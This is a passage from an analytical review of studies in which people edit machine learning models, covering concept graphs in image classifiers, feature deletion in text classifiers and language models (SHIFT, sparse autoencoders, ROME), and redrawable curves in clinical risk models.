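The hybrid models, which also have a second predictor that bypasses the concepts, gained 5.8 points in this experiment, compared with 9.3 for the plain models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that some information about the spurious concept remained in the second predictor. In the study with 30 people, the two designs gained about the same (9.4 and 9.9 points), so a second predictor doesn't always make an edit less effective.

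### From a network to a four-node graph and back

Deleting a weight is the simplest permanent edit. The school-bus graph comes from a more ambitious system, the Human-Neural Network Interface, which lets people replace concepts and edges and then retrains the original network to match the edited graph. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes the system. The manuscript is anonymous and seems to have no published version or public review.

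To find the concepts for a class, the system takes 50 to 100 pictures of it and keeps the regions that most affect the network's prediction. A second program cuts these regions into patches. The system then groups patches that the network represents similarly, and each group is an unnamed candidate concept. It ranks the groups by their influence on the network and puts the top four in the graph. Keeping only the influential regions is meant to exclude the background, but foliage still got into the school-bus graph.

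The edges come from a surrogate model called a graph reasoning network. For each picture, the system looks for patches that match the four concepts of each class and records their relative positions in small graphs. The surrogate learns to reproduce the original network's answers from these graphs. In the process, it sets a number on each edge for how much one concept matters to another, and the system displays only the edges with important values.

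This half of the system comes from *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge and colleagues, 2021), which explained a network but did not change it. Ge and colleagues also compared the surrogate's answers with the network's on pictures with one concept masked out, which is a better test than agreement on ordinary pictures.

An editor then sees the four concepts and the 21 next most important ones, and picks the best four of the 25. The editor can also add or remove edges. The task takes about a minute per class. Every candidate comes from the network's grouping of patches, so the editor cannot add a feature that this grouping missed. By contrast, an expert using ripple-down rules could name any feature of the case.

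Carrying the edit back takes two rounds of training. First, a new graph reasoning network learns to classify pictures from the edited graphs. It learns from the true labels this time, and no longer imitates the original network. Next, the original network trains for 100 passes through the pictures to match a set of target probabilities, a process called distillation. For a class that nobody edited, the target is the probability from a frozen copy of the original network. For an edited class c, it is

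target(c) = P × g(c)

where g(c) is the new graph network's probability for the class and P is the total probability that the frozen copy gives to all the edited classes.

Suppose the frozen copy gives a picture probabilities of 0.3 for school bus, 0.3 for ambulance, 0.2 for fire engine and 0.2 for everything else, so P is 0.8. If the new graph network gives the three vehicles 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the targets are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08, and everything else keeps its 0.2. The edit can therefore shift probability only among the three vehicles. This should limit errors on other classes, although training toward the targets changes weights that all the classes share.

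The training also uses the true labels a second time, because it penalises wrong answers as well as departures from the targets. The network therefore gets extra training on correct answers along with the edit, and either could explain a higher score afterwards.

### Vehicles, mammals and six small collections

The largest test used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It correctly identified 68.78 percent of the vehicles before the edits, 72.28 percent after people described as experts edited the vehicle graphs, and 71.13 percent after 22 students edited them.

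"Expert" here meant someone with a background in machine learning, not a specialist in vehicles. The students had no such background, but they first answered practice questions that taught them how to choose good concepts and edges. The comparison suggests that ordinary users can make these edits after a little instruction, but it does not test what specialist knowledge of vehicles would add. The manuscript gives only one accuracy figure for all 22 students, so readers cannot tell whether some of them made the network worse.

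Accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 69.77 percent both before and after the students' edits. If the vehicle classes improved, the other classes must have lost as many correctly classified pictures as the vehicles gained, apart from rounding. The manuscript nevertheless presents the unchanged figure as a sign that the other classes did not suffer. With the experts' edits, overall accuracy rose to 69.93 percent.

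The mammal experiment has no usable figures. The text reports an improvement of about 2 points on 13 classes of mammals, but the table shows accuracy on those classes rising from 88.33 to 91.64 percent, and overall accuracy rising from 93.06 to 93.61 percent. These figures are identical to those for a separate collection of cat pictures, and they can't be right for ImageNet, where the same network scores about 70 percent.

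People also edited classifiers for six smaller collections:

| Collection | Classes edited | Accuracy on edited classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 of 12 | 88.33% → 91.64% | 93.06% → 93.61% |
| Cars | 2 of 10 | 83.33% → 91.67% | 86.33% → 88.33% |
| Monkeys | 3 of 10 | 78.75% → 85.00% | 90.00% → 93.61% |
| Flowers | 3 of 10 | 78.94% → 85.76% | 82.37% → 85.57% |
| Fashion | 3 of 6 | 61.71% → 67.14% | 73.79% → 74.37% |
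| Buildings | 3 of 17 | 47.78% → 57.78% | 53.73% → 54.51% |

The edited classes improved every time and overall accuracy never fell, but the figures imply losses in the other classes. The percentages for buildings fit a test set with 30 pictures of each building. If so, the network got 9 more of the 90 pictures of edited buildings right but only 4 more of all 510, so it got 5 more of the others wrong. In the fashion collection, accuracy rose by 5.43 points in half the classes. If the classes were equally large, that gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by 2.7 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.58 points, which implies that the other three classes lost about 4 points.

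On the same assumption, the seven flower classes that nobody edited instead gained about 1.6 points. Editing the graphs for orchids, lilies and irises is unlikely to have made the network better at other flowers, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra training.

The choice of classes may also have contributed to the gains, because editors worked on those the original network confused most. If the researchers identified these classes from the test pictures, some will have looked bad partly by chance and would tend to improve after any retraining, while the unedited classes would tend to slip a little. The losses among buildings and clothes would fit this explanation. The test sets were also small. The car percentages are consistent with 60 test pictures of the edited classes, which would make the 8-point gain a difference of five pictures.

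### Deleting every edge, and building a new graph

The results of two further tests in the manuscript are harder to explain by extra training, though it gives little detail about either test. In the first, the researchers trained a network on 400 pictures each of toy buses, tanks and other military vehicles. In the training pictures, all the buses faced one way, all the tanks another and all the other military vehicles a third. The test pictures showed each type in all three poses.

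The concepts in the graphs were sensible parts of each vehicle, but the relative positions recorded in the edges mostly counted against the right answer. The editors therefore deleted every edge and kept the concepts. The retrained network did better on the test pictures. This result meets the first requirement of a trustworthy edit well, because the correlation that the edit targeted did not hold in those pictures. However, the editors did not retrain a copy with the edges in place for comparison, and according to the manuscript, deleting all the edges would usually be too extreme.

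The other test involved objects the network had never seen. The researchers made computer images of objects assembled from balls, cylinders and similar parts, and trained a network on eight of them, A to H. They then described three new objects, I, J and K, as graphs, using parts and arrangements from the first eight. They distilled these descriptions into the network using only pictures of A to H, without true labels. The network then recognised the new objects.

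Extra training on A to H could not by itself have taught the network which object to call J, so this result is the manuscript's clearest evidence that information from a person's graph can reach the network. But the new objects were designed to share their parts with the old ones, and real objects often do not.

### Retraining with the graph unchanged

The missing control is a network retrained in the same way with unedited graphs. He, Shen and colleagues (2024) included this control when they tested an almost identical method in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*. They trained a classifier on 30 classes, mostly military, with 70 training and 70 test pictures of each. It often confused three aircraft carriers, China's Type 001 and Type 002 and Russia's *Admiral Kuznetsov*, which have closely related designs.

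For the Type 001, an editor replaced a patch of background with the ship's island (the tower on its deck) and removed a graph edge between the deck and the railing. For the *Kuznetsov*, the editor replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. For the Type 002, the editor kept the concepts but changed the graph edges between them.

| Network | Type 001 | Type 002 | *Admiral Kuznetsov* |
|---|---|---|---|
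| Original | 69% | 71% | 59% |
| Retrained with the original graphs | 69% | 70% | 58% |
| Retrained with the edited graphs | 74% | 76% | 66% |

Retraining alone did not improve accuracy on these classes, but retraining with the edits raised it by 5 to 8 points. This is the best evidence that editing a graph can improve the network behind it. Average accuracy on the other 27 classes rose from 89.3 to 89.7 percent.

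Still, the edited network got only about 13 more of the 210 carrier pictures right than the control did, on one set of classes. He and colleagues don't say who made the edits or how many people they asked. They also didn't test a random edit for comparison. Replacing the background patch with any other part of a ship might have helped, in which case the editor's particular choice mattered less than it seems.

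Some of the same researchers later ran that second kind of control, but with a program as the editor. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues fit a simple surrogate model with named concepts to the classes that a network confuses most. A program calculates which concepts count most against the right class or in favour of a wrong one, and deletes them. Distillation then transfers the change to the network, much as in the Human-Neural Network Interface.

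In six comparisons across two networks and three image datasets, the program's deletions raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points. Deleting concepts at random, with the same distillation, raised it by 0.30 points. About two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on which concepts the program deleted. If the same proportion applied to GoogLeNet, the experts' edits would account for about 2 of the 3.5 points gained on vehicles. This estimate is rough because the carriers gained nothing from retraining alone.

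People had a smaller part in this study. Thirty paid volunteers looked at pictures from confused classes and rated whether each deleted concept was a cue for the right class, for the wrong one or for both. They tended to say yes to all three. The ratings suggest that the deleted concepts were relevant and ambiguous, but nobody tested whether people would choose to delete them.

Concept names may also mislead. The program deleted "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" to stop a network from confusing sword lilies with bougainvillea. A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum lily, and neither plant has one, so the phrase must be a rough label for something else in the middle of the flower. A botanist asked to edit the list might have dismissed it as irrelevant to both flowers.

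### Removing concepts and retraining

In a more recent experiment with the same type of model, deleting bad concepts often made the model worse, although the pruning study suggests that people can simply delete them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six graduate students in computer science to mark spurious concepts in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, whose concepts are expressed in words, and in PIP-Net, whose concepts are groups of image patches.

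One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in artificial pictures, most of which showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The other was to tell cats from dogs, with the indoor or outdoor setting as the misleading cue. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of animal and background that the model classified least accurately, which is a good test of whether an edit helps on the cases it targets.

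| Worst-group accuracy | Post-hoc model, birds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| After deletion | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| After deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| After deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little but seriously damaged the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this happened because the post-hoc models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and relied on the background rather than on useful concepts. Yuksekgonul's participants had an easier task, since they deleted concepts from only one class in five and left the other classes unchanged. In the bird model, by contrast, deleting "beach" removed it from the whole classifier.

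Ordinary retraining can bring a deleted concept's influence back through related concepts, as in the bird model. The original relied on "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After someone deleted such concepts and retrained the model on the same pictures, "water" was among its top concepts. For landbirds, "bamboo" took the place of "forest" and "tree".

CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first has the original model measure how strongly each training picture shows them. Next it makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, which breaks any link between backgrounds and birds. A small classifier then learns to tell real pairings of background and label from shuffled ones. If it gives a picture probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the picture's weight in retraining is

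u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data, so its η might be 0.9 and its weight 9, while a waterbird by the sea might have an η of 0.4 and a weight of 0.67. These weights make the model's errors on unusual pictures count more. CBDebug also blends images of the deleted concepts into some of the typical pictures, to make the background a less reliable cue.

This method resembles KBANN in that the person gives a direction and the numbers come from examples. It worked better than deletion or ordinary retraining for both models and both tasks, but the results for the post-hoc bird model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points around the mean of 51.9 percent.

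The two students who edited each model often disagreed about concepts named in words. Their agreement on the post-hoc models, which used such concepts, averaged 51 percent for birds and 45 percent for cats and dogs. On PIP-Net, where they looked at image patches instead, it was 98 and 82 percent. A concept may be easier to judge from the image patches it responds to than from its name, although the two models' concepts also differed in other ways.

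Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, choose which concepts to delete from the post-hoc models. It deleted more concepts than the students did. When CBDebug used its choices, worst-group accuracy was 58.3 percent on birds and 87.5 percent on cats and dogs, close to the 51.9 and 89.3 percent with the students' choices. On these tasks, the edits required little more than general knowledge. The study didn't test CBDebug with randomly chosen concepts, so it can't show how much either editor's choices mattered.

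Helping the worst group can also lower accuracy elsewhere. The language model's edits raised average accuracy on birds and hardly changed it on cats and dogs. But on a task of telling blond from dark hair, where the misleading cue was gender, they raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent and lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. Whether that trade-off is an improvement depends on what the model is used for.

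### Editing without retraining

Retraining a large model after every edit is slow. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the retrained model's weights directly. For a model with a single weight θ, let L(θ) be its error on the training data once someone has removed a concept. The new weight is approximately

θ_new = θ_old − L′(θ_old) / L″(θ_old)

where L′ is the slope of the error at the old weight and L″ is how sharply that slope changes. If L(θ) = (θ − 1)² and the old weight is 3, the slope is 4 and its rate of change is 2, so the new weight is 3 − 4/2 = 1, exactly where the error is smallest. For a real network the error has a more complicated shape, and the answer is only an estimate.

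The estimates were close to the results of retraining. After the researchers removed one of the ten concepts from the knee x-ray model, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.841, compared with 0.845 for a model retrained from scratch. When they corrected wrong concept labels in the same data, retraining took almost five hours, while the estimate took less than two and a half minutes.

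A program chose these edits, removing concepts at random or removing those it calculated to have the most or least influence. In another test, the researchers corrupted 10 percent of the concepts, labels or pictures in the bird data and then cleaned them up, which made the model more accurate. They knew exactly what they had corrupted, so they did not have to find the faults, and none of these experiments shows that a person could.

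One test bears on long-term maintenance, the main trouble with XCON. Lin and colleagues did the cleaning in ten rounds, applying each estimate to the model that the previous one had produced. The gap between the edited and the retrained model stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that small errors did not accumulate. Ten rounds is few compared with the thousands of edits that a rule base received, and each round removed faults without adding anything new.

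The method is meant to produce the same model that ordinary retraining would. If the training pictures still contain the spurious correlation, that model may rely on it too. Someone who used the method to delete "beach" from the bird classifier could therefore expect "water" to take its place, as it did when Enouen and Galhotra retrained their classifier.

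## Edits to text classifiers, language models and clinical risk models

In the best study of permanent edits to image classifiers, the researchers had planted a flaw in every model, so people who deleted something odd were usually right. A real model may not have such a flaw. In one large experiment on text with no planted flaws, people's edits did not help on average. When the training text contained a misleading cue, deletions often helped, though sometimes only on text from a different source than the training text.

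### Removing words from a sentiment classifier

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a program that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 features, each a single word or a phrase of two or three words. Each person judged 56 of the most informative features, one at a time. The screen showed the feature in ten extracts, along with the model's F1 scores with and without it on a separate set of 100 reviews. The person kept or removed the feature, and the program retrained if necessary before the next one appeared.

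The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 new ones. Wu and colleagues report that the fall is not statistically significant. It would be significant with the standard deviation they give between participants (0.019), so one of the figures is probably wrong. Either way, the edits did not improve scores on new reviews. People saw the scores on the 100 reviews before every choice, so some of the changes they accepted suited only those reviews. SEEK's users ran the same risk when they tested rule changes on stored patients.

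Participants trusted their own sense of a word more than the scores. They removed 28.3 of the 56 words on average, and the scores favoured removing 25.8. The two lists had about 14 words in common, hardly more than the 13 that random removal would produce:

28.3 × 25.8 / 56 ≈ 13.0

The removals were also narrow. Removing "best" left phrases such as "the best" among the features, so the model could still use much of the same evidence.

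Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions, varying the kind of text, the amount of data, the learning method and the strategy for choosing what to edit. One strategy, copied from real practitioners, was to start with the most badly misclassified document and change features until the program classified it correctly. The researchers expected this to do the most harm, but none of the three strategies had a significant effect on average. The amount of data mattered more. Edits helped slightly with 500 documents and did slight harm with 5,000. A person's knowledge of words probably helps when the program has been trained on little text, and helps less once the program has learned the same thing from examples.

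### Features judged by a crowd

Single words are a small part of what a neural network uses. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people judge features that networks had learned for themselves. Each network had 30 features, and each feature responded to certain phrases of two to four words. The researchers displayed those phrases as a word cloud and asked ten crowd workers which class the cloud suggested, if any. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the feature supported in the network, they disabled the feature. The network's last step was

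p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

f lists the values of the 30 features, W contains their weights for each class, and b is a constant for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Q starts as a matrix of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so setting a column of Q to zero disables one feature. The researchers then refitted W and b on the original training data.

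The first experiment tested whether the crowd's ratings reflected how useful the features were. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the score far more than disabling the ten in the middle, and disabling the ten worst-rated features raised it slightly. On product reviews, disabling the ten worst-rated features lowered the score a little, so although the crowd could rank features, a low rank did not make a feature safe to delete.

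Another experiment used a classifier that predicted from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. It often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The workers, who were told not to count gender words as evidence, disabled about 11 of the 30 features. Two measures of the difference in error rates between the sexes fell, one from 0.250 to 0.163 and the other from 0.338 to 0.149.

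The same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier for abusive messages, which tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because the phrases were abusive. When one annotator instead disabled every feature that involved gender words (18 of 30 on average), most of the bias measures improved, but the F1 score fell by about 4 percent. If a feature mixes a good cue with a bad one, keeping it preserves the bias, while deleting it removes useful evidence.

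### When the test data share the bias

In *FIND*, the workers disabled about 14 of the 30 features in a classifier that separated Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. The network had learned that names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider indicated atheism, presumably because people with those names often posted in the atheist group. The names helped it classify the newsgroup test posts but were useless on the web pages.

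A reviewer who had only the newsgroup posts would have rejected this edit. To see why, divide the test cases into those where the misleading cue points to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one. If q is the share of the first kind, then

change in accuracy = q × (change where the cue is right) + (1 − q) × (change where the cue is wrong)

Suppose that deleting the cue lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on cases where the cue is right and raises it by 40 points on cases where it is wrong. If the cue is right in 95 percent of the test cases, overall accuracy falls by 2.75 points. If it is right in half of them, the same edit raises accuracy by 17.5 points. Accuracy doesn't change if the cue is right in 40/45, or about 89 percent, of the cases.

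Comparing the two parts of the sum distinguishes a bad edit from a bad test. If the editor was right about the cue, accuracy should rise clearly where the cue misleads, even if it falls elsewhere. If accuracy falls in both parts, the edit has removed something useful. A small gain where the cue misleads is harder to interpret, because deleting random features could also weaken the cue's influence. Comparing the edit with a random deletion of the same size would resolve this. Whether to keep a sound edit then depends on how often the cue will mislead where people use the model, which may differ greatly from the rate in the test data.

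This check requires cases in which the cue misleads. If q is 1, deleting the cue can only lower the test score or leave it unchanged, even if the editor is right to delete it. Someone then has to find or construct new cases, for example by swapping the names between atheist and Christian posts.

Even data collected to measure a bias may contain other misleading cues. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tested this by altering features, such as background or lighting, in the pictures used to measure gender bias in image-and-text models. Altering a feature tended to shift the measured bias more when that feature was more strongly associated with gender, although the correlation was only moderate (0.31). A drop in measured bias after an edit to a model can therefore be partly due to the test pictures.

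### Deleting features inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and even a small one has far too many internal features for people to judge them all. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reduced the task to reading one graph. Their method, SHIFT, begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a long list:

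x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the set of internal numbers at one point in the model. Each v is the direction for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is, which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is what the features don't capture. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a person has to work out what each one means by reading texts that activate it and checking which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

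SHIFT then estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's results. The features with large effects become the nodes of a graph, and a similar calculation gives the edges. A person reads the description of every node, decides which ones have nothing to do with the task, and deletes them from the model. Retraining afterwards is optional.

Marks and colleagues edited the concept graph of a classifier that used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The researchers themselves judged 55 of the graph's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

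They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They report P, the percentage of answers that matched the person's profession, and G, the percentage that matched the person's gender if "professor" counts as "male". An answer that gets a male nurse's profession right gets his gender wrong, so the two figures reveal the accuracy on each half of the test:

accuracy where gender follows the training pattern = P + G − 50

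accuracy where gender breaks the pattern = P − G + 50

| Classifier | All biographies | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After the deletions | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After the deletions and retraining | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The deletions lowered accuracy by about 7 points on biographies like those in the training data. If the classifiers had been tested only on such biographies, a very good edit would have looked like a mistake. The last classifier in the table would have looked just as bad, although it was trained on balanced data with the correct labels. Marks and colleagues call it an oracle because it was trained with the information that SHIFT's users lack.

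The researchers' choices also worked about as well as those of a program that used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. Deleting either set gave an overall accuracy of 88.5 percent. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose further after retraining, even though the retraining used the original, biased biographies, whereas ordinary retraining of the bird classifier had replaced "beach" with "water". The deletions in the language model may have removed so much information about gender that little was left for retraining to use.

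This is the strongest result for editing a graph of a language model's features, but the conditions were favourable. The people who made the deletions had designed the test and knew that gender was the misleading cue. They used one small model and one task. They also did not test deleting a random 55 of the 67 features, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from any deletion that large.

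### How far to trust feature labels and deletions

Later studies tested two things that SHIFT's users have to rely on, the labels people give features and the effects of deleting them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that people had labelled for the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. About 82 percent shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, spread over 18 layers of two models. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplied 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits leave about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features:

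2^2.85 ≈ 7.2

Shared labels do little harm when someone wants to delete every feature about gender. They matter more when someone deletes one "plural nouns" feature and expects the model to stop responding to plural nouns, because a hundred other features may still respond to them. The annotators also noted that some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in scientific texts, a difference the shared label hid.

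People also cannot tell from a feature's activity what deleting it will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A standard statistical method ranked one feature most important for the task, but deleting it hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

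Across four models, predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the answer got the direction of a deletion's effect right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, which is worse than chance. This is presumably partly because they looked only at the last position in the text, so they implied no change for a feature that was active only earlier. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each internal number, were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. SHIFT avoids the worst of this problem because it uses gradients to choose which features appear in its graph, but picking features by browsing the texts that activate them does not avoid it.

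The effects of deletions may be particularly hard to predict. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the estimated importance of features with the measured effects of changing them. The estimates predicted these effects better than chance when an edit inserted a feature, but not when it removed one.

There is also good evidence that deleting the right features has specific effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that deleting nine features linked to a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent. As a control, researchers deleted 20 different sets of nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. The drop from deleting the linked features ranged from 4 to 82 percentage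 points, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder. The experiment shows that researchers can find features a model depends on, but not that a person could improve a model by deleting some.

An edit can succeed even if the editor has misunderstood the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case found by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit acted on a direction with two components. One component followed the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. This matters a great deal to someone who relies on the graph to predict which other answers will change, though it may not matter to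 someone who only wants different answers.

Editing named features can be less effective than adjusting the model's internal numbers directly. The same survey cites a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, in which direct adjustment scored 84.5 and adjusting sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

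Some researchers have tried to measure an autoencoder's usefulness for this kind of editing without involving people. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT in which a program chooses the deletions. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

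By this formula, the researchers' own deletions from the biography classifier would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the automated score is a poor guide. When the program deleted 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, so an untrained one would look better than a trained one. With only ten deletions, the score still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores when the program deleted many features. Anyone choosing an autoencoder for people to edit would do better to test it with people, or at least on the intended task.

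### Edits that spread too little or too far

People may also want to change a fact in a language model rather than delete a cue. The edit should change whatever follows from that fact and leave everything else alone. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), using 452 concepts and models that are now old and small. They replaced each concept's definition with another concept's, so that "publisher" might come to mean a very tall building. Then they asked the edited model whether examples such as Victoria University Press still belonged to the concept.

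ROME, a method that changes selected weights, produced the new definition with 92 percent accuracy in LLaMA-2-7B. When the model wrote definitions more freely in the easier half of the test, where the two concepts were related, only 202 of 452 were closer to the new meaning than to the old one. ROME changed only about a third of the answers about examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the model on the new definition, reached 100 percent on the definitions but changed fewer than 1 percent of the answers about examples. The models could evidently learn to repeat a definition without applying it.

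ROME changed about 7 percent of the predictions about unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, while fine-tuning changed about 42 percent of them in GPT-J. The edits were deliberately absurd, and even a person might hesitate to say whether Victoria University Press belongs to a category that now means "very tall building". A low rate of change in the examples is therefore weaker evidence of failure than the gap between repeating a definition and using it. Still, when an engineer edited a MYCIN rule, the program worked out the consequences the next time it ran. A language model may have stored the consequences of a definition separately, in which case editing the definition does not change them.

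Experts who maintain large collections of knowledge want their corrections to spread, within limits. In *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with semiconductor engineers on a dictionary of test names. Each name combines several short symbols, and a language model had drafted the descriptions. When an expert corrects one description, their system infers which symbol was wrong, finds the other tests that contain it, and drafts new descriptions for the expert to approve. The dictionary is text, not a neural network, so the study is evidence about what experts want from an edit and only indirectly about what happens inside a model.

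The researchers consulted six experts while designing the system. The experts welcomed the idea but worried that one misread correction could spread across a large dictionary. Four experts later tried a prototype. Some wanted corrections to spread further, so that a new meaning for the symbol GLS1 would prompt the system to reconsider GLS2 and GLS3. They also wanted to see more clearly how far a change would reach before they approved it, and found it slow to check the results one by one.

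A separate test with drug names suggests that their worry was reasonable. The researchers simulated 160 corrections that should have spread to other entries, and the system tried to spread 159 of them. For 153 of those, it selected no wrong entries. For the other six, it selected 139 wrong entries because one drug's name was part of another's. A correction to tretinoin, for example, spread to isotretinoin, a different drug. The system then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct. On average, 98.6 percent of the entries it selected were right, but that average doesn't show how much harm a single bad correction did. An expert who reads the list of affected entries can catch such a mistake. Someone who edits a neural network usually has no such list and has to find the affected cases by testing.

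### Risk curves that a clinician can redraw

Some clinical models make the reach of an edit easy to see. An additive risk model calculates a patient's risk from a sum of separate terms:

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how much one measurement raises or lowers the total, or a pair of values if the variable is yes-or-no. A clinician can redraw any part of the curve for age that makes no medical sense. These models are not neural networks. The curves are the whole model, so an edit takes effect exactly as drawn, without further training.

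Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. A patient with asthma whose estimated risk of death would otherwise be 10 percent gets an estimate of about 6.3 percent. Setting the term to 0 returns that estimate to 10 percent and does not change the estimate for anyone without asthma.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described such a term in a model of deaths from pneumonia. Asthma appeared to lower the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home patients who needed that care. In an earlier project on the same data, a program that learned rules had found the same pattern. The team had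 then chosen a simpler model over a more accurate neural network, partly because nobody could tell what else the network had learned. With an additive model, Caruana and colleagues could propose removing or redrawing the asthma term.

Removing the term would probably lower accuracy on the hospital's own records, since the asthma patients in them really did die less often. This problem is harder than the one with the newsgroup posts, where web pages without the misleading names were easy to find. The model estimates the risk for asthma patients who receive the usual intensive treatment, but the hospital needs to know their risk without it. Few records show that risk, because few doctors would withhold the treatment. The case for the edit therefore rests on medical knowledge about how the data arose, and comparing accuracy before and after the edit on the same kind of records could not refute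 it. That knowledge doesn't determine the term's new value. Setting it to 0 implies that asthma makes no difference, whereas most doctors would expect asthma to raise the risk. If the model also has a term for wheezing, that term may still cause part of the misleading reduction in estimated risk.

GAM Changer, a tool that Zijie Wang, Caruana and other researchers presented in 2022, lets people redraw such curves on a screen. It shows how each change alters accuracy and which patients it affects, and keeps a history so users can undo edits. Physicians began using it on models of pneumonia and sepsis. The formal evaluation, with seven data scientists, assessed whether the tool was easy to use and suited their work, so it doesn't show that their edits improved the models.

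Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) had a team of physicians review an additive model that predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days. The model was built from almost 16,000 stays at a German university hospital. The physicians examined every curve and removed those they considered implausible or otherwise problematic. The edited model ranked a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for an unedited model of a less readable kind. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the removals. The test patients also came from the same hospital, so relying on a staff habit that the model had mistaken for a sign of good health would still improve its score.
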